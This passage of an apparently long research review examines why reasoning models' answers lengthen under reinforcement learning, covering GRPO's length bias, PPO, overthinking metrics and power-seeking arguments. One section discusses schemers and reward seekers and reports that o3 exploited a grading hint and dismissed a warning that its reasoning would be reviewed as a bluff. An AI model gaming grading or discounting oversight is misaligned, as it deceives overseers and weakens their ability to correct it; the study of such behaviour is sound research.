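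How well elimination works depends on the rule. Sixteen variables make 120 possible pairs. Suppose the output is on in a trial where half the variables are on. If the rule requires both variables in the pair to be on, 28 pairs remain. If it requires exactly one to be on (XOR), 64 remain.

The researchers generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables and ten different rules. They gave them to DeepSeek-R1 and V3 and to the "thinking" and "instruct" versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. Another language model classified the method in each response. Its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 100.

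All four models tended to check pairs one by one in small puzzles and shifted toward elimination as the number of variables grew. For XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the Qwen models almost never used elimination, and the DeepSeek models used it less than for other rules. R1's responses, measured in characters, grew steadily with the number of variables and trials, and were longer for XOR and XNOR. R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate, while V3 got worse on XOR and XNOR as the puzzles grew. V3 failed almost immediately when it had to answer without reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning itself, without a reward for economy.

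The results show models adapting their method to the problem, so R1's extra text was not just padding. They are weaker evidence that the models balance costs against benefits, because the researchers never varied the cost of a token. The number of pairs rises from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen, so a larger puzzle takes more writing whether or not the model economizes. The number of variables and trials also explained only a modest part of which method the models chose. The two models without special training for reasoning made the same shift, so the shift may have little to do with the kind of training that lengthened R1's answers.

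Hu and colleagues also suggest that a model may write more because its attention mechanism, which draws on earlier text, can't reliably hold all the intermediate results. In that case the model would be writing to keep track of those results, without deciding how much effort the question deserves.

Resource rationality is also hard to apply to R1-Zero, whose reward doesn't penalize tokens. Under that reward, a resource-rational reasoner would use every helpful token up to the cap, and so would the classical oracle. If the model stops earlier, there must be another reason, perhaps the risk of being cut off, overthinking, or habits learned from human writers, whose time was limited. We therefore can't use answer length under this reward to tell a resource-rational reasoner from an oracle. They differ in what they would do if they could get compute beyond the budget.

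### Fitness-seekers and the dispute over o3

A model's behavior on closed questions also doesn't show whether its goals extend beyond the episode. Suppose one model's only goal is to answer the present question correctly, while another's is to gain influence decades from now, with good scores as a means to that. Both have reason to work through the question carefully and answer it correctly.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organization, classifies the aims that could lie behind good scores. A fitness-seeker wants its behavior to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. The essay describes three main types:

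- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward in the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the reward credited to its current action.
- A deployment influence seeker wants to shape what the AI does once it is in use, even if that means giving up reward.

A schemer wants influence in deployment as a means to some further goal. A model can also score well because it has what the essay calls a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together produce the behavior training favors. Redwood Research expects all of these to do about equally well in training. The first two types of fitness-seeker behave identically when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models.

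The reward-on-the-episode seeker is closest to BoMAI and so best fits the harmless reading. Redwood Research proposes detecting one with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated system. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motive, while a deployment influence seeker should behave well to avoid being replaced. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer.

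The protection also depends on the episode's length. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which can span several conversations. A model that receives its reward after a short task has little time to take control of anything before then. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, seizing power could become a workable way to get reward. A goal confined to the episode is therefore less reassuring in an agent that works for weeks than in a model that answers one question.

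Researchers had trouble classifying o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. They examined its reasoning after capabilities training but before safety training, and found that it often discussed reward and the purpose of its tests. A common reaction was that o3 was just a reward-on-the-episode seeker, and so less of a concern. One of the researchers replied that nobody could tell what it was. When prompts touched on reward, o3 guessed at length about what the developers wanted it to think they wanted, and its reasoning supported almost any interpretation.

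Another commenter found one test more informative. In it, o3 used a hint about the grading in an obvious way, and the commenter thought a schemer or a deployment influence seeker would have avoided this for fear of exposure. The researcher answered that o3 often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the exploit. In one case, the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, and o3 dismissed the warning as a bluff. A model with long-term aims might also correctly expect that such a minor offense would not lead to serious retraining.

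The researcher still doubted that o3 was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because o3 wasn't capable enough at long tasks. If the motive is unclear even from pages of explicit reasoning about reward, the length of a mathematics solution is much weaker evidence of motive.

### Thorstad's criticism of power-seeking theorems

Uncertainty about a model's aims doesn't make the classical prediction likely. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power, and the strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He observes that money would further many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

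Thorstad objects that some of the leading theorems prove a different conclusion, and that some of the dangers they identify have simple fixes. The theorems also tend to model an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to consider reasons not to, and to leave out moral understanding and the choices of human designers. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the agent strips resources from regions it values little. Designers could give the region where people live a high value, and the agent would then move resources there.

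Thorstad objects to how Turner and colleagues count options. They represent being shut down as a single state that the agent can never leave, and show that most ways of assigning rewards favor keeping more options open. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent also can't leave. The same method then implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Either counting options is a poor guide to what agents do, or designers could avert the danger by telling agents about Dreamland.

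The point about designers applies to R1-Zero, whose developers set the cap, gave it no tools and could have penalized it for each token. But Thorstad mainly disputes claims of catastrophe, and a model could take compute without permission on a much smaller scale. Starting a job on an idle server would count as acquiring compute and would require only a modest tendency to pursue resources, which he doesn't rule out. His bank example also depends on the agent having other values that restrain it. R1-Zero's reward covered only correctness and format, so any respect it had for its operators' limits would have had to come from pretraining.

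## The view that growth is largely a by-product of training

Both views so far assume that longer reasoning helps the model answer correctly. A third view is that much of the growth comes from how the training algorithm turns scores into updates. An algorithm can make long answers more probable even when they earn no more reward than short ones. That extra length would not be evidence of a drive for compute or of careful deliberation.

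### The length division in GRPO

The best-known candidate is a division in the GRPO formula, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified as a source of bias. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens, and the usual version then averages over those tokens. If answer i has L_i tokens and advantage A_i, the objective for one group, leaving out the clipping and the drift penalty, is

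$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where ρ_{i,t} is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. At the start of an update every ratio equals 1. Apart from the constant 1/G, answer i then contributes

$$\frac{A_i}{L_i}\,\nabla \log \pi(o_i)$$

to the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the model's parameters. Here π(o_i) is the probability of the whole answer. The standard policy gradient has A_i where this one has A_i/L_i. Dividing by length therefore has the same effect as changing the scores, so that a right answer earns less the longer it is and a wrong answer costs less the longer it is.

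Suppose one answer in a group of four is right. Its advantage is about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of about −0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 in one of 10,000 tokens. The update therefore pushes down each token of the shorter wrong answer ten times as hard. For right answers of the same two lengths, it pushes up each token of the shorter one ten times as hard.

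The division doesn't always make answers longer. If a quarter of the answers are right at every length, the average advantage at each length is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. It stays zero when divided by length, so the pull toward short right answers cancels the pull toward long wrong ones.

The division matters when accuracy depends on length. For example, a policy might choose equally often among three lengths, of which the middle one works best.

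| Length in tokens | Share right | Average advantage | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4,000 | 55% | +0.69 | +0.17 |
| 10,000 | 10% | −0.35 | −0.03 |

Without the division, the update lowers the probability of the short and the long answers equally. With the division, the three values average about −0.07. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a length becomes more probable if its value is above that average. The 10,000-token answers become more probable, even though they are right no more often than the 1,000-token ones.

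### Dr. GRPO

The same researchers proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which replaces L_i with a constant, such as the length cap. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, was trained on MATH questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, response length rose along with reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, length kept rising after the gains in reward had slowed, but Dr. GRPO curbed that growth. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and it maintained its reasoning performance. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra pretraining on mathematics gave a similar result. GRPO made its answers both longer and more accurate, which could be mistaken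 for the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO greatly reduced the growth in length.

GRPO's biases therefore explain part of the growth in these experiments, especially the growth that continued after reward had mostly stopped improving. They don't explain the rise that both algorithms produced. Because the comparison changes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, it can't show how much each contributes to the difference.

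The researchers also found the division in all five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length. Two of the five implementations belonged to SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, early reproductions of R1-Zero. Answers grew under PPO in both projects, but since their code contained the division, this doesn't show that growth occurs without the bias.

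### R1-Zero's own training

It is unclear whether DeepSeek divided by length when it trained R1-Zero. Later papers write GRPO with the division and cite DeepSeek's 2024 paper on the algorithm. But *DeepSeek-R1* prints the objective twice, in the main text and in an appendix, and neither version includes the division. The printed formula uses a single probability ratio for each whole answer and averages over the answers in the group, so taken literally, it has no length bias of this kind.

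However, the formula may be shorthand. The same paper warns that too low a clipping limit can cut off the gradient for many tokens, which suggests that the software clipped token by token. If the formula omits that detail, it may also omit how the software averaged over tokens.

The lengths of R1-Zero's answers give some indirect evidence. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. Right answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, so both became about eight times as long. The length division favors short right answers and long wrong ones, so if it had caused most of the growth, the wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor.

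The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved many questions that the base model got wrong, so its right answers include harder questions. The comparison also leaves out answers that reached the length limit. A defender of the by-product view can add that if training on wrong answers made the model write at length, its right answers would get longer too, because the model has no advance information about which answers will be right.

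### Shorter answers under GSPO

The same division can make answers shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the division has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The example with equal accuracy at every length supports this, since the effects of right and wrong answers cancel there. But the paper doesn't test the claim by training GRPO with and without the division, and the experiments with Dr. GRPO suggest that the effect can be considerable.

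They expect a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each whole answer. GSPO also clips whole answers, dropping an answer from the update once its probability has moved too far. Developers often set a looser limit for increases in probability than for decreases. GSPO then drops more wrong answers than right ones, so the right answers dominate the update, and dividing by answer length favors the short ones among them.

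Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They changed only the objective. Responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO.

The paper's own algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term in the GSPO objective by the answer's length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. LUSPO made answers longer, although essentially the same correction in Dr. GRPO had made them shorter. On a validation set, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 2,611 tokens per answer after training with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 6,757 and 11,014. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher with LUSPO, rising from 11.8% to 14.7% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the larger.

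These results count somewhat against the claim that growth is mostly an artifact of the division. If it were, removing the division should have shortened the answers here as well. Instead, answers grew further while the model was rewarded mainly for correctness, with a small format reward and a penalty for answers close to the cap. Liu and colleagues themselves accept that reward can also affect length.

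### PPO and problems without a right answer

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that wrong answers can lengthen reasoning in another way. They focus mainly on PPO, which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is the sum of the later changes in this prediction, each multiplied by a setting called λ, often 0.95, once for every token in between.

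The last change is the actual reward minus the final prediction. Call it R. If the earlier changes are small, a token k steps before the end has an advantage of about λᵏR. For a long answer of T tokens, these advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), and averaging over the tokens gives

$$\bar{A} \approx \frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With λ at 0.95 and R at −0.5, the average is about −0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and −0.001 for a 10,000-token one. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative of this average, so a long wrong answer adds less to the loss than a short one. For a right answer, R is positive, so a shorter one lowers the loss more.

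To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. They used only four olympiad problems, which they chose because the model failed them on every attempt. Every answer earned −0.5, yet the answers grew longer during training. No answer of any length succeeded, so the growth can't have come from selecting lengths that worked. This is the clearest example of growth as a by-product, and neither an oracle's drive for more compute nor sensible deliberation would explain it.

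Fatemi and colleagues also show that the loss fell steadily as length rose, and they treat this as direct evidence that minimizing the loss caused the growth. But the formula makes the loss fall whenever failed answers get longer, whatever the reason, so the correlation adds little support for that claim. Their theorem also assumes that the value model never fully learns to predict failure. If it did, R would be zero and the pressure toward longer answers would disappear.

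Setting λ to 1 removes most of the effect. Fatemi and colleagues advise against it because the value model's prediction errors then accumulate over a long answer and make training unstable. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a test on MATH problems, PPO with λ at 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, while PPO with λ at 1 did nearly as well. A developer who changes λ to improve accuracy may therefore also change how long the answers become.

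GRPO shortened answers to unsolvable problems, whereas PPO lengthened them, although longer answers earned no extra reward under either algorithm. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. GRPO's advantages are all zero on unsolvable problems, which leaves only the drift penalty, and the answers probably shrank because shorter ones incur less of it.

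Groups with no usable comparison are common in larger runs too. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, had a model answer each question in two popular training sets eight times. Only 46.9% of the questions in one set and 27.1% in the other produced a mix of right and wrong answers. But in an ordinary run, questions with mixed results also shape the policy, so the collapse that Fatemi and colleagues saw with four problems needn't occur.

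Fatemi and colleagues dispute the usual explanation of GRPO's length bias. They point out that a longer answer has both a larger sum over tokens and a larger divisor. In their account, a negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including the marker that ends it, so the model becomes more likely to continue. But the update also lowers the probability of the tokens before the marker, and the right answers in the group raise the probability of ending. Their argument that GRPO favors the shorter of two right answers relies on the same division by length. Both accounts predict longer answers when most attempts fail and shorter ones when most succeed.

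### Training with and without wrong answers

If wrong answers cause the growth, leaving them out of training should stop it. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL IN NAME ONLY?*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains the model to imitate its own answers after a checker has confirmed them. A second version of this method also made the wrong answers less probable.

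For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average length of wrong answers fell at first and then rose substantially under GRPO and under the version that used wrong answers. Right answers lengthened only slightly. When the model trained on right answers alone, lengths stayed roughly constant. Samineni and colleagues conclude that answers grow longer because training spreads an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens and scales it by length, and that people have mistaken the longer answers for improved reasoning.

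The experiment supports the claim that training on wrong answers lengthens responses. It is weaker evidence about the length division, because the researchers varied which answers the model trained on, not how the algorithm weighted their tokens. Training on wrong answers as well as right ones also raised the model's score on Countdown from about 54% to 66%, and it reached 71% under GRPO. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, though, right answers alone gave the best result.

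Experiments by Mu and colleagues also suggest that wrong answers are worth learning from. They ran GRPO on two models that had learned to imitate R1, and in some runs they removed either the right or the wrong answers just before each update. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8% on AIME 2024 to 36.4% with both kinds of answer, 35.0% with only wrong ones and 34.0% with only right ones. Models trained only on wrong answers also did well on unfamiliar tests and on prompts with distracting text added.

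Models trained only on wrong answers seem to have needed more length than those trained only on right ones. When the researchers limited answers to 8,192 tokens in testing, the small model lost 5.3 points on AIME 2024 after training on wrong answers alone and 3.8 after training on right ones alone. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.9 and 1.3 points, respectively. This fits a possible link between learning from failures and writing longer answers, although Mu and colleagues interpret it as showing that right answers help a model fit the conditions it trained under. If the link is real, some of the added length may be a side effect of updates that also improve the model.

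### Accuracy gains without growth

A model can also become more accurate while its answers get shorter. When Liu and colleagues trained an image model with GSPO, its average score on six visual reasoning benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 43.6 even though its responses became much shorter. Training with GRPO made the responses longer and brought the average to 44.0.

The researchers then added harder, text-only mathematics problems to the training data. GSPO's responses grew instead of shrinking, but the average score was again 43.6, so the growth brought no overall benefit for this model on these tests. LUSPO did somewhat better with either set of training data, at 45.6 and 45.9, so the GSPO result isn't evidence that length never helps with visual questions.

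Fatemi and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. They trained models on three sets of four AIME problems, which the starting model solved in about 38%, 25% and 16% of attempts. Accuracy rose as answers became shorter in all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. This fits their prediction that answers become shorter when the model can solve a problem at least some of the time.

But these models had already learned long reasoning from R1, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model that wrote short answers. The runs therefore don't show that R1-Zero could have reached its accuracy without its responses getting longer.

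### Reflection phrases in base models

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already used phrases such as "wait". The appearance of these phrases in R1-Zero, which its developers presented as an "aha moment", was part of the case for treating its longer answers as a new way of thinking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that when the base model was given 500 MATH questions, its responses included "Aha", "wait" and remarks about verifying the problem. In one response, the model interrupted a calculation to write that it was overthinking and should try again.

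Counting these phrases is difficult because some, such as "wait" and "try again", often appear without any real reconsideration. The researchers left those two off their list and searched for more specific phrases, such as "double-check" and "rethink". They then had another language model confirm that the response did go back over its reasoning. Nearly all the base models they tested showed some reflection. The most common phrases differed between model families, probably because of differences in pretraining data.

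R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing habit more common. That would still be a change in behavior, and the habit could be useful.

To test whether reflection was useful, the researchers took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. They drew 100 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but a model may reflect more when it has already made a mistake. Reflection could correct some of these mistakes and still leave those responses no more accurate than ones that went well from the start. The researchers also note that reflection may have helped the model explore during training, which this test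 can't measure.

### Useless reasoning left by training

Even where longer reasoning helps, some of it may be useless text that training never removed. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that failures first push the model toward long answers, and that training then reinforces the long answers that happen to reach the right result. They see signs of this in R1's reasoning, which contains repetition, irrelevant material and unnecessary code.

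GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which makes this view plausible. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, all of its tokens get an advantage of about +3.87, including those in a detour irrelevant to the solution. A similar detour in a wrong answer gets only about −0.26. Over many questions these pushes should cancel if detours are equally common in right and wrong answers. But a useless habit can spread if it tends to accompany a useful one, for example if a model that checks its calculations also restates the whole problem each time. A gene with no benefit can spread in a similar way when it sits near a useful one on the chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking. Without a per-token penalty, nothing in the reward selects against the habit as long as it doesn't reduce accuracy.

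Fatemi and colleagues took two models that had learned from R1 and trained them further with PPO to find out how much of the reasoning a model could do without. This second phase used only eight MATH problems and no explicit penalty for length. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
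| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

The model's answers became less than half as long on average. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained or improved. The average over the four tests rose slightly, but the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and all three mathematics scores fell by one to three points. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with answers 40% shorter on average. Most of the deleted text was therefore unnecessary, though some of it probably helped with mathematics.

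Both models had learned their long reasoning by imitating R1, so they may have copied its useless habits along with its useful ones. The experiment shows that a finished model can do without much of this reasoning, but it can't show whether R1-Zero needed it earlier in training, when R1-Zero was still learning which kinds of reasoning worked.

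## Whether extra tokens buy accuracy

If longer reasoning is a good use of compute, a model's chance of being right should keep rising as it writes, until about the point where it stops. We would expect this whether long reasoning is a small form of the oracle's drive or ordinary deliberation, so we can't use evidence on accuracy to choose between those two views. The by-product view predicts that much of the text will leave the answer unchanged or make it worse.

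### R1's token use by difficulty

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. The finished R1 solved 61.8% of them in a single attempt, using an average of about 8,800 thinking tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning phase, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

R1 used more than twice as many tokens on the hardest of these problems as on the simple ones. The comparison counts only responses that reached correct answers, so failed attempts don't inflate it. This is consistent with hard problems needing more tokens, although R1 might have solved some of them with fewer.

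The gap between R1 and GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the two models also differ in training data and methods. A fairer comparison also gives GPT-4o more tokens. DeepSeek did this with majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and its most common answer counts. Sixteen attempts at 711 tokens each come to about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, yet GPT-4o's solve rate barely improved. On AIME 2024, 64 attempts raised the rate from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 reached 79.8% with one attempt.

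Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a score of 13.4% means GPT-4o's most common answer was right on about four of them. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent attempts can't build on each other. In a single long chain of thought, a later step can use or correct an earlier one.

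Adding just any kind of computation would therefore not have produced R1's results. But a single long chain also has limits. Voting over 64 attempts raised R1's own accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of the 64 attempts was right on 90% of the problems. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's chains sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. In those cases, starting over may help more than adding tokens to the same chain.

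### Longer answers or better reasoning

Training a model to reason changes how it reasons as well as how much it writes. One way to isolate the effect of writing more is to keep the network fixed and turn the reasoning on or off. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* with the Qwen3 models, which have thinking and non-thinking modes. The table gives some of their results for the largest of these models on school mathematics and questions about dates.

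| Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Words without thinking | Words with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, middle level | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

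Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, because simple questions don't need it and very hard ones exceed what the model can represent. Their results support the claim about simple questions, on which the 14 models they tested took five to twenty times as long with thinking for little or no gain. The results fit the claim about very hard questions less well, since the gain on date questions grows from 3.5 percentage points at the easiest level to 36.7 at the hardest. Accuracy with thinking does level off at around 50% on the harder levels, but without thinking it falls much further.

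A model that has learned to rely on written reasoning may do unusually badly without it, so these gains could overstate what length adds. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a more direct way to separate the effects of training and length. The researchers used budget forcing, which controls how many thinking steps a model takes before answering. They compared the original model with a second version trained on examples of reasoning and a third that also went through reinforcement learning with a reward for conciseness.

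The third version was the most accurate at every number of steps. On average, it gained 14.0% over the original model while writing 14.1% fewer tokens, so longer answers can't explain its improvement. It gained 9.2% over the version trained only on examples, with 41.8% fewer tokens. The two reductions imply that training on examples alone had made answers nearly 50% longer than the original model's.

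The version trained only on examples still benefited from length, with each extra step adding 3.73% to its accuracy, compared with 2.77% for the original. The version with reinforcement learning stopped improving at 68%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting in a model too small to generalize. R1-Zero had no reward for conciseness, so the same split between skill and length may not hold for it.

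Studies of what happens inside the models, surveyed in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), give length a larger role. One study found that reasoning models effectively use about as many layers as their base models. Hu, Gu and colleagues infer that the improvement comes from having more text to draw on, since the computation behind each token is no deeper. Another study found that reflection rarely changes the final answer once a model is in use, but that reflective text in the training data makes the model's first attempt more accurate. A habit such as reflection could therefore improve a model during training but afterwards produce mostly tokens that don't affect the answer.

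### Hard questions and long answers

The 2024 paper *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, by Chen and colleagues, is an early and widely cited use of the term "overthinking" for reasoning models. It found that models often kept reasoning after they had already written the answer, particularly on simple problems.

Comparing long answers with short ones is a poor way to detect overthinking, because hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more errors. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 80% right, but writes 10,000 on each hard question and gets 20% right. Its long answers will be right only a quarter as often as its short ones, even if every token improved its chance of answering correctly.

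In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that require tracking an exact arrangement through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that required 10 moves, 34% of those that required 30, and fewer than 10% of those that required more than 50. They conclude that extended reasoning causes these failures, and argue that errors become more likely with each further step.

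A puzzle with more moves offers more chances to go wrong. With a constant 3% risk of error per move, a model would complete 10 moves without error 74% of the time and 30 moves only 40% of the time. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by just 0.8 percentage points, which is a small benefit but no sign that the extra text did harm.

Reasoning length doesn't track a problem's difficulty closely enough to make up for it. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues reports that the length of a model's reasoning often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that models reason less on the most complex problems, even when they have tokens left. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds that the questions a model most often gets wrong aren't reliably the ones where changing the reasoning length would help.

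Researchers can avoid the problem by letting the model finish its chain of thought, cutting that chain at several points, and making the model answer from each partial chain. This way, only the amount of reasoning changes for the same question.

### Probing one chain at many points

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model produced 16 chains of thought per question. The researchers split each chain into steps at blank lines, aiming for an average of 256 tokens per step. Before the first step and at every break, they had the model give 16 answers.

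Let P(k) be the share of those answers that are right after k steps, and L(k) the number of tokens written by then. If the chain has n steps in all, and k* is the earliest point at which P reaches its highest value, the two measures of overthinking are

$$\text{OR} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{AD} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

The overthinking ratio (OR) is the share of a chain's tokens that come after its accuracy first peaks, and accuracy degradation (AD) is the accuracy lost between that peak and the end. If a 10,000-token chain first peaks at 15 right answers out of 16 after 4,000 tokens and finishes with 12 out of 16, its OR is 60% and its AD is 18.75 percentage points.

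OR averaged 64.3% and ranged from 41.1% to 74.4% across models. AD averaged 9.03 percentage points and ranged from 5.64 to 13.40. One of the Qwen3 models had both the highest OR and the lowest AD, so it generated the most text after its peak but lost the least accuracy by doing so. The averages by subject show a similar mismatch between OR and AD.

| Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Thinking tokens | OR | AD (points) |
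|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

Thinking roughly doubled accuracy, but most of the benefit came early. Someone who knew the right answers and stopped each chain at the best point could match the accuracy of full thinking with 14.2% of the tokens.

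Both measures probably overstate the waste. If every answer at every point is wrong, the earliest peak is at zero tokens, so the chain gets an OR of 100%. A long, unsuccessful attempt at a hard problem thus counts as waste, just like pointless elaboration on an easy one.

Chance also raises the highest of many measurements. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 33 points, about as many as an average chain would have. With 16 answers at each point, the best of the 33 results would typically be about 75%. The chain would then seem to lose 25 points of accuracy, even though the model's chance of being right never changed. Real chains aren't usually so evenly balanced, but Guan and colleagues found some of this effect in their own data. When they used 4 answers per point instead of 16, the average OR rose from 64.3% to 74.7% and the average AD from 9.03 to 11.07 points. They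 don't claim that 16 answers are enough to remove the effect.

A defender of the deliberation view can also object that a model has no answer key. Suppose its answer is 90% likely to be right after 4,000 tokens, and another 4,000 tokens of checking would catch and fix half of the errors. Checking raises accuracy to 95%, but in 90 of 100 cases it only confirms a right answer. Those 90 checks count as overthinking under the OR, but a sensible reasoner would still make them if tokens were cheap.

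Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this problem by defining overthinking as reasoning that continues after its marginal return has fallen below a set threshold. The threshold works like a per-token penalty. Without one, the threshold would be zero, and only reasoning that no longer helped would count as overthinking.

Guan and colleagues measured how accuracy changed from each point in a chain of reasoning to the next. Early in a chain, accuracy rose more often than it fell. Later, most steps left it unchanged, and in some stretches it fell more often than it rose. Useful checking should produce more rises than falls, or at least larger rises, and some of the text fails this test. However, only long chains reach the later stretches, and those chains may come from harder questions.

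Three of the six models learned to reason by imitating R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own, so for those three the study measures how useful R1's style of reasoning is in a smaller model. R1 itself may have made better use of the same number of tokens.

### Correct answers that models abandon

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) uses "verbose overthinking" for reasoning that only repeats a right answer and "harmful overthinking" for reasoning that replaces it with a wrong one. Both waste compute, and harmful overthinking also lowers accuracy. The researchers tested models that answer questions about images, cutting each chain of reasoning at its line breaks and making the model answer from every partial chain.

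Many questions that researchers consider demanding needed little or no written reasoning. If the models had stopped at their first right answer, their accuracy would have been nearly 10 percentage points higher on average, a larger gain than reasoning training had given the original models. Harmful overthinking affected 3.9% of one model's answers to questions about diagrams, but 23.3% of another's answers to a hard set of visual mathematics problems.

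These figures also depend on hindsight, because a chain counts as a success if it was right at any point. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random at ten separate points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Successive answers from one chain are much more alike than independent guesses, so luck should matter less, but it could still account for some of the correct answers that the models seemed to abandon.

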